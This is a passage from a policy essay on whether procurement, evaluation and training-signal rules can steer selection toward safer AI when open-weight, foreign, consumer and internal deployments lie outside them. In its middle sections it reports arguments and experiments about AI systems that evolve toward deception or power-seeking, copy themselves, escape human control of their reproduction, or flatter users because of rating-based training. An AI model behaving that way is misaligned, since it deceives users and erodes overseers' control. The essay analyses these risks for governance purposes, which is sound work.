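# Whether rules that reward safer AI work when large parts of the market lie outside them

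## What it means to govern selection among AI systems, and which markets the rules miss

Selection among AI systems is the process by which some models come into wide use and serve as the basis for later ones, while others fall out of use. Companies, consumers and programmers take part when they choose one model over another. Governments take part by buying AI systems, requiring tests before a system goes on sale, and restricting the kinds of feedback that companies may train on. These measures can make a safer model more likely to win customers, but they do not cover large parts of the market, and a model that loses a government tender may still succeed elsewhere. It is an open question whether the measures change the overall mix of AI systems or only the mix where they apply.

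The idea of selection comes from evolutionary biology, where Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for it in 1970. Boudry and Friederich quote them in *The Selfish Machine?*, a philosophical paper on AI and evolution. First, the members of a population differ (variation). Second, members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (unequal success). Third, parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). Any population that meets these conditions undergoes selection, whether or not its members are alive.

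Suppose one customer-service model, Model A, attaches a warning to answers that are probably unreliable, while Model B gives every answer with the same confidence. Shops prefer Model B because their customers complain less. Its maker earns more, buys more computing power and builds next year's version from the same parameters and training data, while other firms adapt copies for banks and airlines. Model A's maker loses money and switches the model off. After a few such rounds, most customer-service models in use give every answer with confidence, though nobody intended this. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the three conditions that produce this result: variation, inheritance, and success that depends on behaviour. A control market kept the first two but removed AI agents at random, so that behaviour no longer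 affected success.

Selection among AI systems is faster than selection among animals because, as *From Firms to Computation* (2025) points out, a company can copy a successful system into many organisations at once. It is also messier, because developers take features from their rivals as well as from their own earlier models. Boudry and Friederich expect this borrowing to be especially common where companies publish their models openly. One route is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Traits can therefore spread between markets with rules and markets without them.

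### Changing the rewards when no new model appears

The *selection environment* is the set of conditions that determine which AI systems people keep, copy and build on, and which they drop. A government can change this environment to influence which existing models do well, or it can limit variation, for instance by forbidding companies to train or release certain kinds of model. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), combines both approaches. It proposes controlling the copying of AI systems, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and reshaping selection pressures so that deception loses its advantage.

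Changing the rewards can shift the market even if no new models arrive. Suppose Models A and B each have half the market and no other model ever appears. If use of Model B grows by 20 percent a year while use of Model A stays level, Model B has 86 percent of the market after ten years. A rule that gave Model A the same advantage instead would lift Model A to 86 percent. Ronald Fisher published the general theorem in 1930: without mutation, average fitness can only rise. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) takes this theorem as its starting point. If fitness means the factor by which a model's use grows in one round, the average rises in each round by the variance of fitness divided by its mean. Selection continues until all the models in use grow at the same rate. It cannot supply a trait that no existing model has, so somebody has to build a new model to introduce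 one.

The speed of selection varies a great deal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) follows six fixed types of AI from equal shares through 200 generations and finds that selection takes long when the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. In the two-model market, a model that starts with 1 percent and grows 20 percent a year faster than its rival needs about 25 years to reach half. With a 5 percent advantage, it needs about 94 years. The paper also finds that the mix of types lags behind changes in the environment. A survey taken soon after a rule comes into force may therefore find little change even if the rule works, and one taken soon after its repeal may find safe models that are already losing market share.

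### Three kinds of rule and four places outside them

A *selection rule* changes which traits give an AI system an advantage. Purchasing rules do this through what the government buys. A ministry might buy customer-service models only if they warn users about doubtful answers, which would give those models customers that others cannot win. Evaluation rules require a model to pass a test before release. A regulator might require developers to measure how readily a new model helps with making weapons, and to hold back any model that fails. A third kind of rule applies during training and limits the *training signal*, which is the feedback, such as user ratings or time spent, that a developer trains a model to increase. A law might forbid the makers of companion apps to train on the minutes that children spend chatting. Any of these rules can have side effects because some traits are *correlated*,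 meaning that they change together, so rewarding one also changes the other.

The *covered segment* is the part of the market where a given rule applies and somebody enforces it, and *coverage* is that segment's share of total demand for AI. The rest of the market is the *uncovered segment*. Four parts of the market are often uncovered.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* and, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes, modify the model as they like. A programmer who retrains one to remove its refusals and posts the result online has sold nothing to a ministry and may never have dealt with a regulator. Foreign developers are also out of reach when a small business subscribes over the internet to a model whose maker has no office, staff or assets in the country. Government purchasing rules miss consumer apps, such as companion apps, because these make their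 money from users' subscriptions and attention, not from sales to the state. In *internal deployment*, a developer uses its own AI systems inside the company, for example by having an unreleased model write the code for its successor. A rule that takes effect at the moment of sale does not cover that use.

These four categories overlap. A foreign company's open-weight model running inside a companion app belongs to three of them, so adding up their sizes would overstate what the rules miss. Measuring coverage by revenue would understate it, because internal deployment generates no sales. Coverage also differs from rule to rule. For example, a limit on training signals may cover a companion app that no purchasing rule affects.

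### Gaps, arbitrage and displaced demand

People who doubt such rules often confuse three things. One is a gap in coverage, which exists when a rule never applied to some activity. Nobody has to do anything to create the gap, and by itself it narrows the rule's scope without undoing any of its effect.

*Regulatory arbitrage* means arranging a product or business so that a stricter rule does not apply, while the activity stays much the same. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes firms spreading functions across jurisdictions, splitting systems into modules that each stay below a legal threshold, and replacing a regulated practice with an equivalent one in a different form. It treats these as rational responses to competition and lists the displacement of risk separately. The distinction is useful because buyers can switch models even when no seller has tried to avoid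 a rule, as when a hospital finds the approved model slow and subscribes to another.

A legislature can close a gap by extending the rule. It can counter arbitrage with definitions based on what a system does rather than how its maker packages it. Displaced demand is harder to address through legislation, and making the approved products good enough that buyers stay may be more promising.

*Leakage* is the part of a rule's effect that is lost when the activity it restricts grows in the uncovered segment. For example, in a hypothetical market of 100 equal buyers, 40 are in the covered segment and 60 are outside it. Half the buyers in each segment use Model A and half use Model B. A rule then bars Model B from the covered segment, where 20 buyers had been using it.

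| What the 20 buyers do | Covered: A / B | Uncovered: A / B | Total using A | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 20 / 20 | 30 / 30 | 50 | – |
| All switch to Model A | 40 / 0 | 30 / 30 | 70 | 0% |
| 12 switch, 8 leave and keep Model B | 32 / 0 | 30 / 38 | 62 | 40% |
| All leave and keep Model B | 20 / 0 | 30 / 50 | 50 | 100% |
| All switch, and 10 buyers outside get Model A too | 40 / 0 | 40 / 20 | 80 | 0%, with outward spread |

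The strong claim is that rules on AI only move selection elsewhere and so achieve nothing overall, as in the row with full leakage. The weak claim is that rules work less well than their coverage suggests, as in the row with 62 buyers. The last row shows *outward spread*, a rule's effect on products sold outside the covered segment. The best-known case is the Brussels effect, in which companies also adopt European Union standards outside the EU.

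In every row after the first, the covered segment contains only Model A, so a regulator's report of full compliance is not evidence for or against either claim. Telling the claims apart requires counts from both segments before and after the rule, and a comparison with a similar market that had no new rule. The comparison matters because AI use is growing fast anyway, so growth outside the rule proves little by itself. If the strong claim is right, use of Model B outside should rise by about as much as it fell inside, starting around when the rule took effect. A clearly smaller rise would fit the weak claim, and no rise would count against both.

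Leakage can occur even when no buyer leaves the covered segment, so tracking the buyers who leave is not enough. A developer that can no longer sell Model B to ministries may cut its price elsewhere and win new customers there. Evidence on what the same developer sells inside and outside the segment would help to detect this.

### Whether market selection is dangerous at all

Selection rules are worth having only if an unregulated market favours traits that need correcting. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that it does. As Boudry and Friederich present his argument, AI systems developed under economic and national competition will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. On this argument, companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.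 Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and Hendrycks expected it to do the same with machines.

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development can satisfy the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also satisfies them, yet it has produced many docile breeds, because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends mainly on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if humans decide which of its members reproduce, and it goes feral if humans lose that control. GPT-5 came from decisions made by people at a company, not from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes. They add that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them for lethality, much as some people breed dogs to fight.

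Boudry and Friederich draw their historical evidence from aviation and nuclear power, both of which became safer under competition. Airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But their claim that competition need not erode safety depends on consumer preferences for safety, strict regulation and liability law setting the selection pressures. Aviation's record therefore gives little reason to expect the same improvement in a part of the AI market with no strict rules, where customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is. Boudry and Friederich also say regulation may achieve less for AI because AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot work from a short list of known failures, and because its inner workings are opaque even to the engineers who build it.

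Müller and colleagues similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They are much less confident that AI will remain in the breeder scenario. Farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect human control over them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which does affect control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from one co-author's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

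In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess computers for strength for decades without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak because he and Friederich had described chess programs as having a narrow goal and no conception of what they are or how they affect the world. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems without those limits.

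The exchange continued in PNAS in July 2026. In a letter, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but argued that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle and argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. They also pointed to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited weaknesses in a host computer to do so. They do not call this evolution, but they regard it as an opening to the ecosystem scenario.

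Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replied that breeders have always selected on outward traits, for millennia without knowing genetics. That is true, but his paper with Friederich includes an example that supports the opposing view: breeders have repeatedly produced poisonous potato plants when a dormant gene became active again. Evaluation rules also select on outward behaviour, so they share this weakness.

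Boudry also argues that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This seems too strong where developers train on user ratings. If flattering or misleading answers earn better ratings, the next version will produce more of them, even if the model has no wish to deceive. Boudry nearly concedes this when he lists sycophancy among the products of present-day domestication.

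We can judge selection rules without settling much of this dispute. Boudry accepts that breeding AI for engagement may cause social harm, and he compares it to designing cigarettes to be addictive. That harm is reason enough to consider a rule, whether or not the process counts as blind. The dispute matters more for which rules could work. As long as people decide which systems to copy, a rule can change what they gain from their choices. Once systems copy themselves, a purchasing rule has nobody to influence, and only direct control over copying remains. The two sides agree on policy here, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

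### Which uncovered segments resemble breeding

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter in PNAS, object that the line between breeding and ecosystem will be hard to govern by until somebody makes it measurable. They would assess each AI deployment for five properties:

- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
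- whether it has ways of varying, such as retraining, merging or rewriting itself;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance or the evasion of controls select among the variants;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workflows of institutions.

They then suggest thresholds that are mostly yes-or-no conditions for release, such as no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing and no unsupervised self-deployment. They also want developers of high-impact agentic systems to keep lineage records showing which prompts, model merges and reward models went into each system. Although the letter does not discuss it, these records could also show whether a trait common in the uncovered segment came from a model in the covered one, or the reverse.

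*Real-World Robot Evolution* offers a simpler scheme, which sorts evolving robots by whether humans take part in selection and whether they take part in reproduction. Of the four uncovered segments, internal deployment is the closest to breeding under this scheme, because a single company decides which systems to copy and which to retire. Outsiders have no say in the criteria, however, and the company may lose some control as models design more of their successors. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, humans still decide which lineages receive computing power, but the programs determine what their descendants are like.

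Foreign developers also select their models' traits deliberately, as breeders do, but they have different customers and governments to satisfy. A foreign government's rules may shape those models as strongly as domestic rules would, in whatever direction that government prefers.

Consumer apps are a mixed case because the company controls copying, but millions of users do much of the selecting through their choices, mostly without any particular trait in mind. Darwin called the equivalent on farms "unconscious selection", and Boudry and Friederich place it between deliberate breeding and the blind selection of nature. Boudry argues that many selectors with different tastes make it less likely that one type of AI will win everywhere, just as breeders developed many kinds of dogs. This is plausible for hobbyists, but less so for apps whose makers all use time spent as a training signal, because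 they are in effect breeding for the same thing.

Open-weight models are the case least like breeding. They are easy to copy and modify, and Müller and colleagues think the result resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that medieval crops also came from thousands of uncoordinated farmers. By his test of who controls reproduction, he is right so far, since people still choose which models to download and which modified copies to pass on. But the original developer has lost control of the lineage, and requirements such as Rana and Singh's recommendation that agents be signed and revocable are hard to impose on a copy already on somebody's computer. If such a copy could run as an agent and reproduce without anyone deciding that it should, it would be feral in Boudry's sense.

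## What the rules on purchasing, evaluation and training signals cover and exempt

A rule's wording determines how much of the market it misses. In the United States, the main purchasing rules for AI come from the Department of Defense, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies how to manage their spending, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use. The European Union's AI Act imposes extensive evaluation duties. Limits on training signals are much rarer, and the nearest examples are in rules on companion chatbots.

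### What the OMB memo rewards

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, OMB's director, Russell Vought, told agencies how to implement it in a memo usually cited as M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo sets two conditions for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", meaning it answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, so its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

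The condition on uncertainty would favour Model A from the earlier example, which warns users about doubtful answers, over the model that presents every answer with equal confidence. Neutrality is harder to reward because people disagree about what it is. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) cites a Stanford paper's claim that true political neutrality in AI is impossible in theory and in practice.

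Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. They may ask for more, such as what the content filters block or how the model did in the vendor's own bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo mainly requires vendors to supply information. It does not forbid any particular model, as Ferraro (2025) points out in *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

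Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. This is a serious weakness in a selection rule. If an agency relies on the vendor's documents, a vendor with an overconfident model and good paperwork can win the contract, and will keep it unless officials test the model or users complain.

The memo binds executive and military departments, independent agencies and corporations that the federal government wholly owns. Within that group it has several exemptions:

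- National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable.
- Agencies need not apply the requirements to models that they obtain under a free, open-source licence. They should still check such a model before using it.
- The memo does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for administration, for example when a building firm drafts its invoices with a chatbot that the contract never called for.
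- Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before they extend one.

The memo also expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB renews it. Two years is a short time for selection to work. In the two-model market described earlier, a 20 percent annual advantage would raise Model A's share of users from 50 to only 59 percent in that time, even if the rule covered every buyer.

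The Department of Defense issued its own guidance and contract templates in October 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the guidance makes compliance with M-26-04 mandatory but lets officials adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. The duties also apply to subcontractors that help supply the AI. The M-26-04 memo exempts national security systems, and this exemption matters most at the Department of Defense because it runs so many of them.

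### How the GSA clause shrank

GSA issued three versions of its AI contract clause in 2026. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was a draft released in March. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the narrower June draft. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the final text, which is dated 28 September and took effect on 19 October.

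| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | An LLM will process government data | The government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and its data goes into or comes out of that LLM |
| AI that contractors use themselves | Covered when used to perform the contract | Exempt if incidental to the main purpose of the purchase | Exempt if the government neither receives nor accesses the tool |
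| Foreign AI | Forbidden | Contractors must use US-run models as far as possible | Much the same, with an exception for fully open models |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | Both required | Both required | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |

The change in scope is larger than it may look. The final clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot for its staff, but normally not when it hires a consulting firm whose analysts use the same chatbot to write a report, even though some government data may pass through the model. A contracting officer can decide otherwise, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

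Industry had pushed for a narrower text. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected to the June draft, partly because it might exclude open-source AI. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on the data rather than on who made the model. The final clause adopts much of this approach, since it binds subcontractors only if they handle government data.

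GSA's final AI contract clause also treats open models differently depending on how much their makers publish. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a fully open model is one whose architecture, parameters, code and training data anyone can inspect. An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training code and data are not public. Contractors need not pass the clause's requirements on foreign ownership and control down to suppliers of fully open models, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

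Whether M-26-04 applies depends on the licence instead. A foreign open-weight model with a free, open-source licence can therefore fall outside the memo when an agency downloads it, yet be subject to GSA's requirements on origin when a contractor builds it into a product for the same agency. The two texts probably differ because they address different risks. Public parameters let an agency run a model on its own computers, but without the training data it is hard to tell what a foreign developer taught the model to do.

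Neither text requires a developer to change the model it sells to everyone else. A vendor can add instructions for federal users and leave its commercial product unchanged. It may have good reason to do so. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a think tank, told FedScoop that American companies would lose international customers if the policy succeeded in shaping their models.

The GSA clause separates the two markets further. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor that builds a custom version for the government must reserve it for government use. When the contract ends, the contractor must normally delete that version, including any parameters it fine-tuned. This is a reasonable way to protect confidential information, but it also makes it harder to carry improvements over to later commercial models. If fine-tuning for an agency made a model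 more likely to state its uncertainty, the developer could not build next year's commercial model from those parameters. It would have to produce the trait again from other data, and would do so only if other customers wanted it.

The final clause is also vague about what it rewards. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" because she considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could understand "ideological" in very different ways. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy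 & Technology thought the final text still left some room for political pressure, though less than the drafts did.

A developer can respond to a measurable standard by improving its model, but with a vague one it has to guess what current officials will like, and their successors may like something else. Over several administrations, a vague rule could push models in opposite directions and have little lasting effect.

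### When the government penalises safeguards

Purchasing rules may reward safety too weakly, and in early 2026 the US government used its buying power against a developer's safeguards. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the AI company insisted on keeping two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. Reuters reported that in March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred government contractors from using its technology in work for the US military. GSA ended Anthropic's agreement under OneGov, a programme of pre-negotiated prices for federal buyers. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* adds that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology.

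Losing the OneGov agreement cost Anthropic little in direct sales, because it was charging the government $1 for access. The supply-chain label was a greater commercial threat because it affected contractors. A defence company that used Anthropic's model to write software for the military had to replace it, whether or not the Pentagon had ever bought the model. The penalty for keeping safeguards therefore covered this kind of use, which M-26-04 partly exempts and GSA's final clause mostly leaves out.

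GSA's March draft would have made a similar demand of every AI vendor on its contracts. It required an irrevocable licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The draft said that this did not oblige anyone to retrain a model, so a vendor could have met the terms with a model that refused some requests because of its training, as many refusals do arise. But an agency that disliked those refusals could have bought from a competitor, which would have given developers a commercial reason to train models that refuse less.

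The government has a reasonable case. Legislators and courts are supposed to decide what the state may do, and a private supplier's policy is a poor substitute for them. An agency also needs to know that a system will not stop working in an emergency. But the law often lags behind new uses of AI, and a supplier's refusal can be the only check on a use that legislators have not yet considered. Whichever side is right, selection in this part of the market favors models and companies with fewer limits.

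GSA later withdrew much of the demand. The June draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract and to features that the vendor already offered commercially. The final clause still overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, but it also requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails. An agency that values guardrails then has a chance to object or to suspend the model, although the notice itself does not stop the change.

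GSA's penalty did not last either. In late October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reported a new deal that gave federal, state, local and tribal buyers a 40 percent discount on Anthropic's models. An interruption of a few months is unlikely to change which models dominate the market, but it may have changed what developers expect. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic could drop a safeguard before anyone asks it to.

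Purchasing rules can also discourage compliance with other governments' rules. The March draft required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with any foreign or commercial regulatory framework. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the final clause keeps a version of this requirement for foreign governments. Disclosure is not itself a penalty, but a vendor that adjusts its model to satisfy European law must now report this to an American customer that prefers models free of foreign control. The vendor might choose to keep separate versions instead.

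### Evaluation duties in Europe and Washington

The EU's AI Act applies whoever the customer is. It covers AI that companies place on the EU market or put into service there, and some systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. At least on paper, it therefore covers foreign developers that sell to Europeans.

The Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

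The Act therefore requires developers to document most general-purpose models but to test only the largest. Even the largest models don't have to reach a set score. Their developers have to look for dangers and reduce them, which rewards careful companies over careless ones, but two models that behave quite differently can both satisfy the law.

Open-source models get a partial exemption. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on its use need not supply the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. The duties on copyright and training content remain. The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk, so the developer of a very large open-weight model has the same testing duties as the developer of a closed one.

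Modified copies are a bigger gap. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if doing so takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power. The programmer in the earlier example, who removes them and posts the result online, would usually have no duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, although other laws might apply.

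The Act also exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Its treatment of models that companies use only internally is more complicated, and the duties are limited.

The Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the *National Law Review*'s article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025, so any current evidence on the Act's effects is mostly about documentation and the testing of a few large models. Companies may already be preparing for the high-risk rules, but the delay also gives them longer to sell systems that would fail them.

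The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. It signed the Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) with AI companies on 29 September 2026. In December it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

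These commitments apply to the company, so auditors could in principle examine models a developer uses internally and has never sold. But a company that did not sign has no obligations, and one that did can presumably withdraw. An audit also changes selection only if somebody acts on the result, such as a bank that refuses to buy from a developer with a bad report.

Some states have binding AI safety laws, and at least one is preparing to enforce them. In November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the state's Responsible AI Safety Education Act and other AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring. Without enforcement staff, developers that a law covers on paper may in practice be outside the rules.

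### Do any rules limit the training signal?

A government could curb companion apps that train on the minutes users spend chatting by regulating the product, for example by requiring a reminder to take a break, or by banning that training signal. Nearly all existing rules regulate the product.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and it must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law exempts several kinds of chatbot, including customer-service bots and certain video game characters. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal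 users and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

Neither law stops a company from using the time people spend with a chatbot as a training signal. An earlier version of the California bill came closer. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision. Like the two laws, it covered what a chatbot does rather than how it is trained, but it would have made one profitable result of engagement training unlawful.

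A product rule is weak when the company's training continues to work against it. A chatbot that shows the required reminder can follow it with a message so affectionate that the user stays. If the company trains the chatbot to increase the minutes users spend with it, later versions will tend to produce more such messages. The regulator then has to identify and forbid each new tactic. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques is broader, but it applies only where the manipulation causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

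China has gone further towards regulating training. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would bar providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and would require a user's separate consent before training on that person's interactions. Because the consent requirement applies to training data, it is closer to a limit on the training signal than anything in the two American state laws. But a company could still train for engagement on the conversations of users who consented. The ban on design goals might prevent that, but a company could say its goal was user satisfaction while still measuring satisfaction by the minutes users spend on the service.

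GSA's purchasing clause sets one of the firmest limits on training data. To protect confidentiality, it bars contractors from using government data to train or improve models for other customers unless the contract expressly allows it. If federal employees tend to prefer careful answers, the clause could unintentionally keep that preference out of the general model's training and give everyone else's preferences more weight.

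Legislators prefer to regulate products because products are easier to inspect than training. An inspector can open an app and check whether the reminder appears, but needs access to a company's records and staff to find out what it trained on. Purchasing can give agencies some of this information, since M-26-04 lets them ask vendors about training that affects a model's accuracy. This helps little with companion apps, which governments rarely buy.

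### Four segments under six sets of rules

The rules do not all exempt the same parts of the market. The table shows how the main rules apply to the four parts that rules often miss.

| Rule | Open-weight models | Foreign developers | Consumer apps | Developers' internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Exempt under a free, open-source licence | Covered when an agency buys | Not covered | Not covered |
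| GSA clause | Covered inside a purchased product | Covered, and at a disadvantage | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Partly exempt unless they have systemic risk | Covered on the EU market | Covered through the underlying model | Limited duties |
| White House Accord | Only signatories' models | Not covered unless they sign | Only signatories' apps | Possibly covered through company-wide controls |
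| California and New York companion laws | Covered when an operator runs one as a companion | Covered when they serve users in the state | Covered if they are companions | Not covered |
| China's draft on human-like AI | Covered when used in a public service | Covered when they serve the public in China | Covered if they interact emotionally | Not covered |

At least one rule applies to each segment, but these rules often reward a different trait from the one that matters there. Companion laws cover consumer apps but not the training signal. GSA's origin requirements reach some open-weight models, but they favour American control, which gives little indication of whether a model is honest or safe.

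The rules also vary in strength. The AI Act can impose fines on developers that never sell to a government, while the Accord depends on its signatories' cooperation. Counting the covered cells would therefore be a poor way to estimate coverage. The texts also don't show what share of AI demand lies in each cell.

### Ways round the AI Act

Companies can also enlarge the gaps. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) studied how firms might do this under the AI Act. They use the legal term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count as avoision, a tactic must comply with the letter of the law, defeat the law's purpose, and benefit the company, financially or otherwise. The concept is close to regulatory arbitrage but emphasizes the law's purpose.

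Yew and colleagues sort the tactics by how much of the law a company escapes. The most ambitious aim to stay outside the Act altogether, either by keeping a product at a distance from the EU market or by arguing that it is not an "AI system". The Act's definition refers to machines that operate with some autonomy, so a company might add a human who approves each output and claim that the system only gives advice. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so adding a human may hardly reduce the risk to the public.

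A company that cannot leave the Act's scope may try to qualify for an exemption, for example by presenting a commercial model as open source or as scientific research. Japan similarly killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. Failing that, a company can aim for a category with lighter duties, as Chrysler did in 2001 when it designed a small vehicle to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

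Companies have a considerable incentive to find lawful ways around the AI Act. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17 percent. Fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue discourage open violations and make lawful avoidance more attractive. However, they found little documentation of such avoidance under the Act so far, and they rely on cases from other industries to show that the tactics they describe are plausible.

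GSA's final purchasing clause usually exempts a contractor's own use of AI, so a company that does not want to meet its terms could stop selling access to its chatbot and instead sell reports that the chatbot writes and an employee checks. The agency would still depend on the model's accuracy but would have no right under the clause to test it.

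## What formal models predict when only part of a market is regulated

The text of a rule shows where it applies, but not what happens to a trait that one part of the market penalises and another rewards. Biologists have studied this problem for almost a century, because many species live in several habitats and a gene that helps in one can do harm in another. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (Bürger, 2013) traces the theory to work by J. B. S. Haldane in 1930 and Sewall Wright in 1931. Howard Levene published another important model in 1953. More recently, researchers have modelled AI regulation itself, including how developers and users react to the rules.

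All these models are too simple to forecast the AI market. They are useful because they show which facts the outcome depends on, such as whether a developer sells the same AI model everywhere.

### One trait in two segments

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that some customer-service models have an unwanted trait, overconfidence. They give every answer with full confidence, as Model B did, while the others warn users about doubtful answers. Use of the careful models stays level from one round of competition to the next, so their fitness is 1. In the covered segment, a rule reduces use of the overconfident models by a fraction s each round, so their fitness is 1 − s. In the uncovered segment, customers like confident answers, so these models have a fitness of 1 + t. Coverage is c. In the examples, s is 0.3 and t is 0.1, so use of the overconfident models falls by 30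 percent per round in the covered segment and grows by 10 percent in the uncovered segment.

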